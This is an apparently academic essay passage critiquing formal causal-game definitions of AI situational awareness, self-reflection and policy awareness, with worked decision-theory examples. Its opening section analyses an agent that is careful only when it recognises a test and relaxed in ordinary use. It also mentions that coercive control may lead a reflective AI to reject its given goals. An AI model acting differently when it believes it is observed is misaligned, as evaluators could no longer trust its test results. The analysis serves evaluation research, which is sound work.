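Every agent satisfies the definition if it is read literally. Since s is one of the decision's parents, the agent already observes it, and telling the agent s changes nothing. The definition can exclude an agent only if s is something the agent doesn't observe directly, so that telling it s adds an information link.

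The account of unawareness has a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues write that an agent that isn't aware of its situation makes the same decision whether or not it is informed. But such an agent already acts as it would if it were informed, so it meets their definition of awareness.

Three example agents may each be in a test or in ordinary use, and each can be careful or relaxed. The first is always careful. The second recognises tests without being told and is careful only in them. The third adapts to its situation only when told which one it is in, and is otherwise careful.

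| Agent | Test, not told | Test, told | Ordinary use, not told | Ordinary use, told | Meets the printed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful | In both situations |
| Careful only in tests | Careful | Careful | Relaxed | Relaxed | In both situations |
| Adapts only when told | Careful | Careful | Careful | Relaxed | Only in the test |

The always-careful agent passes even though its behaviour doesn't depend on its situation. A program that prints the same sentence forever would also pass. The agent that adapts only when told passes during a test by luck, because its default happens to be correct there. If its default were relaxed behaviour, it would pass in ordinary use instead. If one conversation in ten were a test, it would count as situationally aware 90% of the time without ever working out whether it was being tested.

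Two further requirements deal with these cases. The first is response, which the definition of belief already includes. The second is agreement across situations. Writing e[s] for a setting in which s is the actual situation, they are:

- Response: D[told test](e) ≠ D[told ordinary use](e).
- Agreement: D(e[s]) = D[told s](e[s]), both when s is a test and when s is ordinary use.

| Agent | Responds | Agrees in both situations | Aware under the amended definition |
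|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | No | Yes | No |
| Careful only in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts only when told | Yes | No | No |

Two situations are still too few to rule out luck. Suppose an agent adapts when told which situation it is in, but otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to be careful. Its choices will match the ones it makes when told in both situations a quarter of the time. With ten independent situations, the chance of matching in all of them falls to 1 in 1,024. The situations should also differ in their details. An agent that is careful whenever it reads the word "exam" may do well until it is given a test that doesn't contain the word, or until a student mentions an exam while asking for help revising.

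The amended definition can also miss awareness, because the always-careful agent may know it is in a test and see no reason to act differently. A tester could check for this by changing the incentives, for instance by giving the agent a reward of 1 for being careful in a test or relaxed in ordinary use, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can tell the two situations apart could then get 1 every time, while one that can't, and considers them equally likely, expects only 1/2 whatever it does. The method works only if the agent learns of the reward and wants it.

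The definition of a situation includes the agent's impact on the world, but Chen and colleagues exclude from s anything that the agent's decision affects, since otherwise the graph would contain a loop. This rules out the agent's impact, which is exactly what its decision affects. One could instead include in s the rule that links the decision to its effects. The decision doesn't influence this rule, which Hammond and colleagues would call a mechanism variable. An agent would then be aware of its impact if it already acted as it would after learning the rule, for example that its messages go to real customers.

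The agent's identity is harder to include. The formula treats identity as one more value that the agent can learn, so it can't distinguish telling system A "A is in a test" from telling it "you are in a test". If A doesn't know that it is A, only the second message will help it.

Finally, the printed definition applies to a situation "of which i is aware", so it presupposes the awareness it is meant to define. It can be read more charitably as describing when an agent acts on awareness it already has. Even then, the always-careful agent meets the definition, although it doesn't act on its awareness.

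In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues keep the formula and the words "of which i is aware". The limitations they list are their reliance on one theory of consciousness and their restriction to language models. They drop an earlier assumption that agents are rational, meaning that agents adapt their policies to their surroundings to maximize their own utility. Without this assumption or some other rule for choosing policies, the game no longer determines what an agent would do if told its situation, so a researcher has to tell the agent and observe what it does. An appendix in both versions describes situational awareness as making correct decisions based on one's situation. This differs from the formula's condition, because an agent can make the same mistake whether or not someone tells it its situation.

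### Self-reflection without a reflecting agent

For self-reflection, Chen and colleagues turn to counterfactuals. Let c be the cause of the agent's decision (the values of the decision's parents), d the decision and U the agent's utility. Let c′ be a cause that did not occur. If it had, the agent would have decided on d* and received U*. The agent can reflect on its decision if

π(D[c′] = d* | d, c) × (U* − U) > 0

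The left-hand factor is the probability that the agent would have chosen d* under c′, given what it actually did. Since a probability can't be negative, the condition holds whenever this probability is above zero and U* is greater than U.

The formula for self-improvement exchanges the roles of the two causes:

π(D[c] = d* | d′, c′) × (U* − U) > 0

Here the agent is supposed to consider c before c′ and the corresponding decision d′ occur, and so make a better decision. But the formula doesn't represent time or the act of considering. It has the same form as the formula for self-reflection, with different labels.

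A simple machine can satisfy the definition. Suppose an awning opens over a café's terrace whenever a sensor detects rain, and the awning's utility is the café's takings, which are 20 on a rainy day and 50 on a dry one. On a rainy day, the awning opens. Had it been dry, the awning would certainly have stayed closed and the café would have taken 50, so the formula gives 1 × (50 − 20) = 30, and the awning counts as reflecting on its decision. On a dry day, the formula gives 1 × (20 − 50) = −30, and the awning counts as unable to reflect. The result reflects the effect of the weather on takings, because the formula changes the weather along with the decision and attributes the whole difference to the decision.

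The definition of harm in the text contradicts its formula. In words, a decision is harmful if the agent would have fared better without it, so U* is greater than U. The printed formula is the one for self-reflection with "< 0" in place of "> 0", so it requires U* to be less than U. By this formula, the awning does harm on every dry day, when the café does best. Reversing the sign to match the text would make harm and self-reflection the same condition. An appendix also describes harm as leaving another agent worse off, but the formula includes only the deciding agent's utility. The 2025 version repeats these formulas.

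One could hold the cause fixed and ask whether a different decision would have been better in the same circumstances. This removes the effect of the weather, but an agent that made the best possible decision would fail this test, however carefully it had deliberated, while one that made an obvious mistake could pass. The modeller does the counterfactual reasoning, not the agent, so the existence of a better decision doesn't show that the agent compared it with the one it made.

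Showing that the agent makes the comparison requires a second decision, which the assumption of one decision per agent rules out. Suppose the agent later faces a similar choice and can observe its first decision and the result. Let S be the statement that another decision would have been better the first time. If the agent's second decision responds to S, and the agent acts as though it had observed whether S is true, it is using an assessment of its first decision. A program that abandons a slot machine after a run of poor payouts could pass this test in a small way, since the results of its earlier choices change what it does, even though it does not evaluate whether it should pursue payouts.

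### Assessing one's own goals

Ward's account of self-reflection requires an agent to consider its values and how it came to have them, as well as find a better decision. Ward draws on Frankfurt, who considered desires about desires essential to being a person. Smokers have such a desire if they wish they didn't want cigarettes, but not if they only regret buying an expensive brand.

Formally, an ordinary desire is a ranking of outcomes, and a second-order desire is a ranking of such rankings. A reluctant smoker has a utility function u that ranks smoking above abstaining, but would prefer to have v, the utility function of someone who doesn't crave cigarettes. A causal game represents u as part of the parameters θ, but has no way to represent the preference for v over u. The agent can therefore work out which policy is best according to u, but not whether u is worth maximizing.

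The mouse example shows the problem with using the game's own utilities to answer the second question. A mouse that likes cheese goes right and reaches it with probability 0.7. Suppose it could turn into a mouse that gets 1 for avoiding cheese and 0 for reaching it. After the change, it would go left and avoid the cheese with probability 0.7.

| The mouse's choice | Value if reaching cheese is good | Value if avoiding cheese is good |
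|---|---|---|
| Keep liking cheese and go right | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Come to dislike cheese and go left | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each goal ranks highest by its own standard, and the game contains no other standard by which to judge them. More generally, an agent that already follows the best policy for u can't do better by u's standard by adopting a different goal, unless the change of goal itself has effects, for instance because others respond to it. A shopkeeper known to be vengeful may suffer fewer thefts than a forgiving one, and might choose to become vengeful for that reason. That choice would serve the shopkeeper's existing goal of protecting the stock, without assessing whether the stock matters.

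A modeller can represent part of the smoker's predicament with fixed utilities by treating today's smoker and tomorrow's as two agents. Today's smoker values tomorrow's health at 10 and can take a pill that removes the craving but lowers utility by 1. Tomorrow's smoker will smoke only if the craving remains. Taking the pill is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to today's smoker and refusing it is worth 0, so today's smoker takes it. The smoker changes one desire, but only because doing so serves another, the desire for health, which the model keeps fixed. If the modeller added a standard for judging the desire for health, that standard would have to be fixed too, and the same problem would arise one level up.

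### A mechanism variable for utility

Hammond and colleagues' mechanism variables might help, since a utility variable has one just as a decision does. With this variable in the graph, a modeller can give the agent a different goal and predict how its policy will change. A game with one fixed utility function can't express this change of goal.

But the agent can't change this variable. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, the arrows added between mechanism variables lead only into the agents' decision rules, so nothing in the game affects the parameters that shape the agents' policies. An intervention on the utility mechanism comes from outside the game, as when a developer retrains a system.

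The utility mechanism also doesn't always represent what an agent wants. In the mouse's graph, it gives the probability of getting a utility of 1 on each side, which is initially 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left. These numbers swap if the cheese is moved to be on the left with probability 0.9. They also swap if the cheese stays where it is and the mouse comes to prefer avoiding it. The graph is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the world or the mouse's preferences changed. To separate the two, the modeller has to add a chance variable for the cheese's location, so that the utility mechanism represents only the mouse's preferences.

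To represent an agent that can revise its goals, the modeller would have to add at least three things: a decision, R, about whether to keep the present goal; a variable for the goal the agent will pursue afterwards, with an arrow from R; and information available to the agent about its present goal, such as that goal's origin. The two goals need separate variables because a decision that changed the goal it was based on would create a loop.

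The response-based approach gives a rough definition of self-reflection, though neither Chen and colleagues nor Ward proposes it. Let S be a statement about the agent's goal, such as that the goal resulted from a labelling error in training. The agent reflects on its goal if R responds to S and the agent would keep the goal when S is false and replace it when S is true. For example, a courier system might stop favouring North after finding that it does so only because someone mislabelled the delivery records.

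This only partly succeeds. A program that resets its goal whenever an error flag appears would pass, so a tester would need to try many reasons for and against a goal, including some the designers hadn't anticipated. The definition also doesn't specify the standard by which the agent decides. If the courier system drops its preference for North because it wants parcels to arrive on time, it has corrected a means to a fixed end, like the smoker who takes the pill. If it starts to question whether parcels should arrive on time, the model needs a rule for choosing between goals, and expected utility provides one only once someone specifies whose utility to use.

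Ward wants a theory of self-reflection to describe how an agent's goals change over time, including when the agent would settle into maximizing a single utility function. That depends on how the agent judges its goals. A mouse that judges every goal by its present goal has already settled, whether it likes or dislikes cheese. An agent that judges its goals by where they came from might change them several times or never settle. Ward adds that people who control a reflective AI system too coercively may give it reasons not to endorse the goals they gave it. In a game with fixed utilities, such a system could change its policy in response to coercion, but not its goals.

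## Defining an agent's awareness of its own policy

An agent with fixed goals may or may not know the policy it uses to pursue them. Suppose the courier system recommends North unless a customer mentions a delay. The system may know that the recommendation is its own decision without knowing what it will recommend. It may also know its policy, and so can predict what it would recommend to a customer who mentioned a delay. Finally, it may know what else depends on the policy, such as the recommendations of other copies of the same model.

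These three kinds of knowledge concern different parts of a graph with mechanism variables. Let D be the decision and Π the mechanism variable above it, whose value is the agent's policy. An agent that knows it has a choice knows that D is its own. An agent that knows its policy knows the value of Π. An agent that knows what else depends on its policy knows which arrows lead out of Π, apart from the one to D. In the graph of the mouse on the ice, there are no other arrows out of Π, so the mouse's policy matters only through its choice. When someone can predict the agent or run a copy of it, Π also has arrows to other variables.

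### Decision theories as operations on a graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses these arrows to compare decision theories, which are procedures for choosing an action given one's beliefs and goals. Unlike causal games, its graphs include a probability distribution for the decision from the start, so the agent can have beliefs about what it will do and draw conclusions from them.

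Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the graph, one path leads from Π to the decision D and another from Π to the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on what the agent is like. The decision and the prediction together determine the payoff U.

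The three best-known theories evaluate the options as follows:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, using E[U | D = d]. The action is evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, using E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts the arrow from Π to D, so the action is no longer evidence about what is in the closed box. Whatever the box contains, taking both is worth $1,000 more.
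- Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy, using E[U | do(Π = π)]. Both the action and the prediction depend on the policy, so taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

The evidential and causal calculations also condition on anything relevant the agent has observed, but the functional one does not. Suppose both boxes are open, and the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million can gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes, so evidential and causal agents both do so. But the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so these agents average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent whose policy is to take only the second box whenever it is full averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

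MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent gets this second result only if it evaluates whole policies instead of single actions and stops conditioning on what it sees. An agent that evaluated policies but still conditioned on seeing the full box would again conclude that it should take both boxes.

Accurate knowledge of its own policy can hinder an agent in the evidential calculation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic agent that fully understands itself gives probability 0 to every action it won't take, so it can't condition on those actions. Slight uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. In their example, an agent will take the best action only if a cosmic ray hits its hardware. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the agent's usual action is worth 8, and damage from a cosmic ray reduces the payoff by 5. Conditional on taking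 the best action, the agent is damaged and gets 10 − 5 = 5, so it prefers its usual action. Intervening on the action gives the right comparison, 10 against 8, because setting the action directly is not evidence of damage.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Two agents running the same code play a prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent knows that the other runs the same code.

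If a program intervenes on its own action, the copy's action does not change. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better, by 1 + q. The copy does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 each. If the program instead intervenes on the policy it shares with the copy, either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so the best policy is to cooperate.

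The second calculation depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. One could change a single program's policy, for instance by altering the compiled code on one machine. The two policies then have a common cause, the source code, but neither affects the other. MacDermott and colleagues call this the physical notion of causality, and in their physical model an agent that chooses its policy still defects. The agent cooperates only if we suppose that the same code would behave differently wherever it runs, so that the copy's policy depends on the agent's own. They call this model logical-causal.

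Together, these distinctions give six decision theories:

| What the agent does in its calculation | Newcomb's problem | With both boxes open | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the action and its observations (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the action, given its observations (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Does the same in a logical-causal model | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
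| Conditions on the policy, ignoring observations | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the policy in a physical model, ignoring observations | One box | One box | Defect |
| Does the same in a logical-causal model (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Causal decision theorists argue that I should defect against my copy because nothing I do now can change its choice. If it cooperates, defecting gets me 5 instead of 3, and if it defects, defecting gets me 1 instead of 0. On their view, pairs of cooperators end up richer only because each was lucky enough to face another cooperator. Some philosophers similarly hold that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational. According to Soares and Fallenstein, many decision theorists accept that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself.

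The defender of defection can also agree that a programmer who writes the code for both machines should make them cooperate, since that choice causes both actions. But someone who can alter only one program after the copying should make it defect. The dispute is about which of these positions an agent is in while it deliberates.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that it is closer to the programmer's position. The paper treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that both programs compute, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world compute the same sum. An agent that imagines a different output should therefore imagine it for both programs. The paper also denies that such problems reward irrationality, because Newcomb's predictor responds to what people do, however they reach their decision, and anyone can get the million by predictably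 taking one box.

They acknowledge a serious weakness in their position. If the function outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, so an agent that asks what would happen if it output "defect" is asking about an impossibility, like a different answer to 6,288 + 1,048. No one has a satisfactory theory of such questions. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent would not know how to answer them by experiment. One could estimate the effect of an action by randomly assigning actions to similar agents and recording the payoffs, but there is no known procedure for randomly assigning the output of a mathematical function.

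An agent can avoid the problem by conditioning on its action, and this also works for imperfect copies. Suppose the other program makes the same choice with probability m. The agent expects 3m conditional on cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m conditional on defecting. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If m is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

Cooperators do not necessarily know themselves better than defectors do. A causal decision theorist may know that it and its copy both have a policy of defecting, and still defect, because it thinks only the effects of its action should count. A program that always cooperates may know neither its own policy nor its copy's. To separate knowledge from decision theory, a tester could pay each player an extra 0.1 for correctly predicting the copy's move. A defector or cooperator that knew both policies would predict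 correctly and earn the 0.1, while a cooperator that did not know its own policy could only guess.

### Knowing the policy but not the place

Two copies could also share a random policy. If each independently cooperates with probability c, each gets 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c² on average. This rises from 1 when c is 0 to 3 when c is 1, so they have no reason to randomize. In a related problem, where a single agent makes the same decision twice, a random policy is best.

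*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses mechanism variables to represent Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem. A driver is on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and never leaving is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

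Fox and colleagues distinguish absent-mindedness from ordinary forgetfulness. A forgetful agent doesn't remember what it saw or chose earlier, but can have a different decision rule for each decision. An absent-minded agent doesn't remember whether it has already made the decision, so it has to use the same rule both times. The ordinary graph can be the same in both cases. Only adding the mechanism variables shows the difference, because the absent-minded agent has one policy variable with arrows to two decisions, and each arrow represents a separate random draw from that policy.

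If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, she leaves at the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and never leaves with probability p². Her expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing one coin before the journey and following the result at both exits would give her at most 1, because she would either leave at the first exit or never leave.

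The driver knows her policy but not where she is, and she can use the first to estimate the second. With p = 2/3, she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two journeys out of three. When she finds herself at an exit, the probability that it is the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. She can also use her policy to predict what she will do later:

- If she leaves now, she gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
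- If she continues from the first exit, she leaves at the second with probability 1/3 and otherwise drives on, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If she continues from the second, she gets 1. This averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so she has no reason to depart from her policy. She would have a reason to depart from either policy without randomness. If she knew that she always continued, she would be equally likely to be at either exit. Leaving would be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2 and continuing would be worth 1, so she would leave. If she knew that she always left, she would be sure that this was the first exit, so she would continue, expecting to leave at the next exit and get 4.

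These calculations follow an approach due to the economist Robert Aumann and two colleagues, in which the driver controls only her present action. She would make a mistake if she used her estimate of her location to choose a new policy for both exits. If the odds are held at 3/5 to 2/5, a policy of continuing with probability 1/3 appears to be worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.6 for her present policy. But a driver who adopts it will average 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per journey instead of 4/3, because the odds come from the old policy and a driver with the new one would reach the second exit much less often. As with the two open boxes, an agent has to evaluate a whole policy from the standpoint it had before it learned where it was.

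Knowing its own policy can help an agent make up for forgetting its earlier actions. Fox and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If the two moves differ, he loses automatically. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If Bob tosses a separate coin each time, his moves differ half of the time, and he averages −1/2 when Alice shows heads and tails equally often. If he tosses one coin at the start to choose between "always heads" and "always tails", and knows on the day which policy he chose, he averages 0.

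This works only because Bob remembers the result of the first toss, which is an extra variable in the graph with information links to both of his decisions. But what he remembers is a policy, and he can confirm his move without remembering that he submitted it.

Absent-mindedness is common in artificial agents. Many game-playing agents learn a policy that depends only on the current state of the game and use it at every step. Fox and colleagues count these agents as absent-minded because all of their decisions follow the same rule and none can depend on what came before.

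### Using one's own inclination as evidence

The agents so far have made predictions from knowledge of their policies, but an agent might know less and still learn something useful by noticing what it is about to do. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim illustrate this with a casino that exploits its customers' habits. Hidden factors, such as whether a machine's lights are blinking, influence which of two machines a gambler feels like playing. They also influence the payouts, because the casino has designed the machines to pay less to people who follow their instincts.

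A sober gambler wins with probability 0.1 on the machine they are drawn to and 0.5 on the other. Each machine is the tempting one half the time. A gambler who always follows the inclination wins with probability 0.1. One who always plays the same machine, or tosses a coin, wins with probability 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.3. One who notices which machine is tempting and plays the other wins with probability 0.5. For drunk gamblers, the payout probabilities are 0.2 on the tempting machine and 0.4 on the other. An inspector who assigned people to machines at random would find a win rate of 0.3 on each machine and might conclude that it makes no difference which one they play.

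Maiti and colleagues represent such a strategy as a function h from inclinations to actions. Let X′ be the gambler's inclination and Y the payout. The value of h is

Σ Pr(X′ = x) × E[Y under do(X = h(x)) | X′ = x]

where the sum runs over the possible inclinations. There are four such functions for two machines. The gambler can follow the inclination, h(x) = x, oppose it, or play one of the two machines regardless. They call these strategies counterfactual because each term concerns what would happen if someone who was about to do one thing did another.

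A gambler could learn that opposing the inclination is best without knowing anything about the hidden factors. Before each game, they would note which machine they were about to play, toss a coin to decide which one to play, and record the result. If people change their minds before acting, Maiti and colleagues count the last intention as the inclination. The method assumes that a habit of opposing one's inclinations doesn't change them, but someone who has left the tempting machine a hundred times may begin to feel drawn to the other one.

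Maiti and colleagues argue that Hammond and colleagues' structural causal games can't represent inclinations. A decision in such a game has no natural cause, and because the noise variables are independent, no hidden noise can affect both what an agent is inclined to do and what it receives. This is correct if the inclination has to be the decision variable, but a modeller can instead add the hidden factor and the inclination as two chance variables, with an information link to the decision from the inclination but not from the hidden factor. The resulting causal game gives the same values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It doesn't represent the inclination as the gambler's own, since the graph would be the same if a stranger had suggested a machine.

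Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, extend the approach to games with many steps. In one example, two friends play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. If they ignore their instincts, they average −1 each when both cooperate and −1.9 each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector averages −0.5 and the other player −7. In each round, hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, are bad for each player with probability 0.6. Players with accurate instincts feel like cooperating when their circumstances are good and defecting when they are bad, while players with mistaken instincts feel the reverse.

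| First player | Second player | Payoffs if instincts are accurate | Payoffs if instincts are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instinct | Follows instinct | 0, 0 | −2.4, −2.4 |
| Tit for tat | Follows instinct | −3.56, −0.08 | −1.56, −4.28 |
| Always defects | Follows instinct | −2.4, 0 | 0, −8.9 |

Tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does worse against accurate instincts than constant defection, although it is normally a strong strategy in this game. An opponent with accurate instincts defects in 60% of rounds, so tit for tat does too, but one round later, when the circumstances have changed. Defecting against such an opponent is worth −2.4 and cooperating is worth −5.3, so tit for tat averages 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.4 × (−5.3) = −3.56. The last column shows that instinct alone isn't enough, because players with mistaken instincts also need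 to know that those instincts are mistaken. If both know this and do the opposite of what they feel like doing, they get 0 each.

The other experiment uses Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player pays one chip to enter and receives one card before a single round of betting. Maiti and Bareinboim add body language that gives a player a correct hunch about the opponent's card 80% of the time. When the players took turns going first, those who could use their hunches made money on average against opponents who followed the standard equilibrium strategy. Maiti and Bareinboim show the winnings only as a rising curve.

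A single hand shows roughly how large the advantage is. Suppose a player with the Queen faces a bet from an opponent who bets with the King three times as often as with the Jack, as the equilibrium strategy requires. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips if the opponent has the Jack and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. If the player has a hunch that is right 80% of the time, they should call when the hunch points to the Jack, which happens with probability 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.35. The opponent then has the Jack with probability 0.2/0.35 = 4/7, so calling is worth 2/7. The player folds the rest of the time and averages 0.35 × 2/7 − 0.65 = −0.55, which is 0.45 chips better than without the hunch.

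In both experiments, the successful players have information that their opponents aren't allowed to use. An ordinary player who saw the same body language and knew how reliable it was would gain just as much. The results are therefore good evidence that inclinations can contain useful information, but they don't show that players who examine themselves reason better.

The option of using an inclination can harm a player only if opponents respond to it, because the player can always ignore the inclination. In an example by Maiti and colleagues, if Player 1 can't oppose his inclination, Player 2 does best by following hers, and each gets 0. If Player 1 can oppose his inclination, doing so is his best choice whatever she does. He would get 2 and she would get −2 if she kept following her inclination, so she switches to a fixed action and both get −1. Player 1 would be better off if he could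 convince her that he never looks at his inclinations. Maiti and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage in which players choose which types of strategy to allow themselves. This requires a commitment that the other player can trust, since Player 1 would gain by secretly breaking it.

### Which ability is policy awareness

The gambler who plays the less tempting machine knows what they feel like doing on one occasion. They may not know why they feel that way, or which machine would tempt them if the lights stopped blinking. Knowing this one inclination is therefore different from knowing their policy, which also covers what they would do in other situations.

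The term "policy awareness" best fits knowledge of the policy itself, meaning what an agent would do given each possible observation. The definition shouldn't require the agent to choose by intervening on its policy, since causal and functional decision theorists can know their policies equally well and disagree about what to do with that knowledge. Knowing what else depends on the policy is a separate ability. A program may know that its copy will act the same way it does without knowing what either will do. A player who knows that it is their turn in a game is aware of a decision, but may not know what they will do.

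No one in this literature gives a formal definition of policy awareness in this sense, but the tools already described are enough for one. Let π(d | o) be the probability that the agent chooses d after observing o, and let q(d | o) be the probability that the agent itself gives to choosing d if it observes o. The agent is aware of its policy if it takes q to be about itself and two conditions hold:

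- Agreement: q(d | o) = π(d | o) for every action d and every observation o that it might make.
- Response: if its policy were π′ instead of π, then q would match π′.

The second condition rules out lucky guesses. Suppose the courier system read in an old description of itself that it always recommends North, and its belief in this happens to be true. If the developers retrain it to recommend South and it still believes it recommends North, it met the first condition before the change but never met the second. For an agent that is only roughly right, the error is the largest difference between q and π. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 but thinks she always continues has an error of 1/3.

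The definition needs a separate requirement that the agent take q to be about itself, because a program in the position of Castañeda's soldier could meet the other two conditions without doing so. The definition leaves open how the agent knows its policy, whether by introspection, by reading about itself, or by learning to predict its own actions from experience.

A harder problem is that an agent's belief about its policy can change the policy. If the driver thinks she always continues, she will leave at the next exit, and if she thinks she always leaves, she will continue. Such a belief can be accurate only if the agent would still follow the policy after taking the belief into account. For the driver, this means believing that she continues with probability 2/3.

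Even then, some agents can't have an accurate prediction of their next action. Suppose an agent in front of two open boxes takes only the second box if it is empty and takes both if it is full. If the predictor fills the second box whenever she predicts that the agent will take it alone, she will be wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that predictions in such problems should depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its action. A predictor can correctly foresee what this agent would do on seeing the second box full and what it would do on seeing it empty. The agent can know both facts too, and so be fully aware of its policy, even though any prediction of its action that the boxes revealed to it would be false.

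## Modelling an agent that predicts its own actions

An agent can learn its own policy from experience by predicting its next action, observing what it does and adjusting its estimate. Most mathematical models of learning agents do not include this process, because they describe only the agent's surroundings. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a well-known example. Roughly speaking, it considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Its own actions are inputs to each environment, and its model does not predict them.

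An agent that leaves itself out of its model of the world is at a disadvantage when other agents are trying to predict it. A goalkeeper trying to predict a striker has to consider what the striker expects the goalkeeper to do, and so needs a model that includes the goalkeeper. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents whose models include themselves. They call these agents embedded, and agents like AIXI, whose models don't, decoupled.

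### Predicting actions and observations together

An embedded agent has a list of possible universes. A universe λ gives the probability of every sequence of the agent's actions and percepts (its observations and rewards), so it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action, e the percept that follows, and w(λ | h) the probability that the agent gives to λ. The agent predicts its own action by averaging over the universes:

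ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

Meulemans and colleagues call this the self-model. Once the agent has acted, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in, and only then predicts what it will perceive:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

Suppose a delivery robot knows that it and a second robot come from the same batch. Half of all batches are cautious, meaning that their robots brake on wet leaves with probability 0.9, while robots from the other batches brake with probability 0.1. The robot at first gives itself a probability of 0.5 of braking. If it sees the second robot brake, the probability that their batch is cautious rises to 0.9, and its prediction for itself rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it brakes first instead, it will expect the second robot to brake with probability 0.82.

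Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It updates its beliefs about its policy only on its actions and its beliefs about the environment only on its percepts, so it would stay at 0.5 in both cases.

An embedded agent can ignore its self-model and find the policy with the highest expected reward, using ρ(e | h, a) to predict the results of its actions. Or it can plan only a step or so ahead and use its self-model to predict its later actions. For example, suppose a gym pass costs 30 and covers ten visits, each worth 5. An agent that plans all its actions buys the pass and gains 20. An agent that plans one step ahead and predicts it will make only half the visits expects to lose 5, so it doesn't buy the pass. If it gets a few free visits first, it will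 go every time, because going is worth 5 and staying at home is worth nothing. Once its self-model predicts more than six visits in ten, it buys the pass.

The self-model becomes accurate if the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which they do if the agent assigns nonzero probability to the universe it is actually in. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts then approach the true probabilities. The agent therefore comes to satisfy the agreement condition for policy awareness, but only for observations that actually occur. Unusually, the true universe depends on the agent's initial beliefs, because it contains the agent, whose policy depends on those beliefs.

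### A prisoner's dilemma with a possible copy

Take the payoffs from the earlier dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the other player. The agent gives probability q to its opponent acting exactly as it does, and 1 − q to its opponent choosing at random. It is also unsure what it will do itself, and considers both actions equally likely. It therefore has four universes to consider:

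| Universe | Probability | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | q/2 | 3 |
| Both defect | q/2 | 1 |
| The agent cooperates and the opponent chooses at random | (1 − q)/2 | 1.5 |
| The agent defects and the opponent chooses at random | (1 − q)/2 | 3 |

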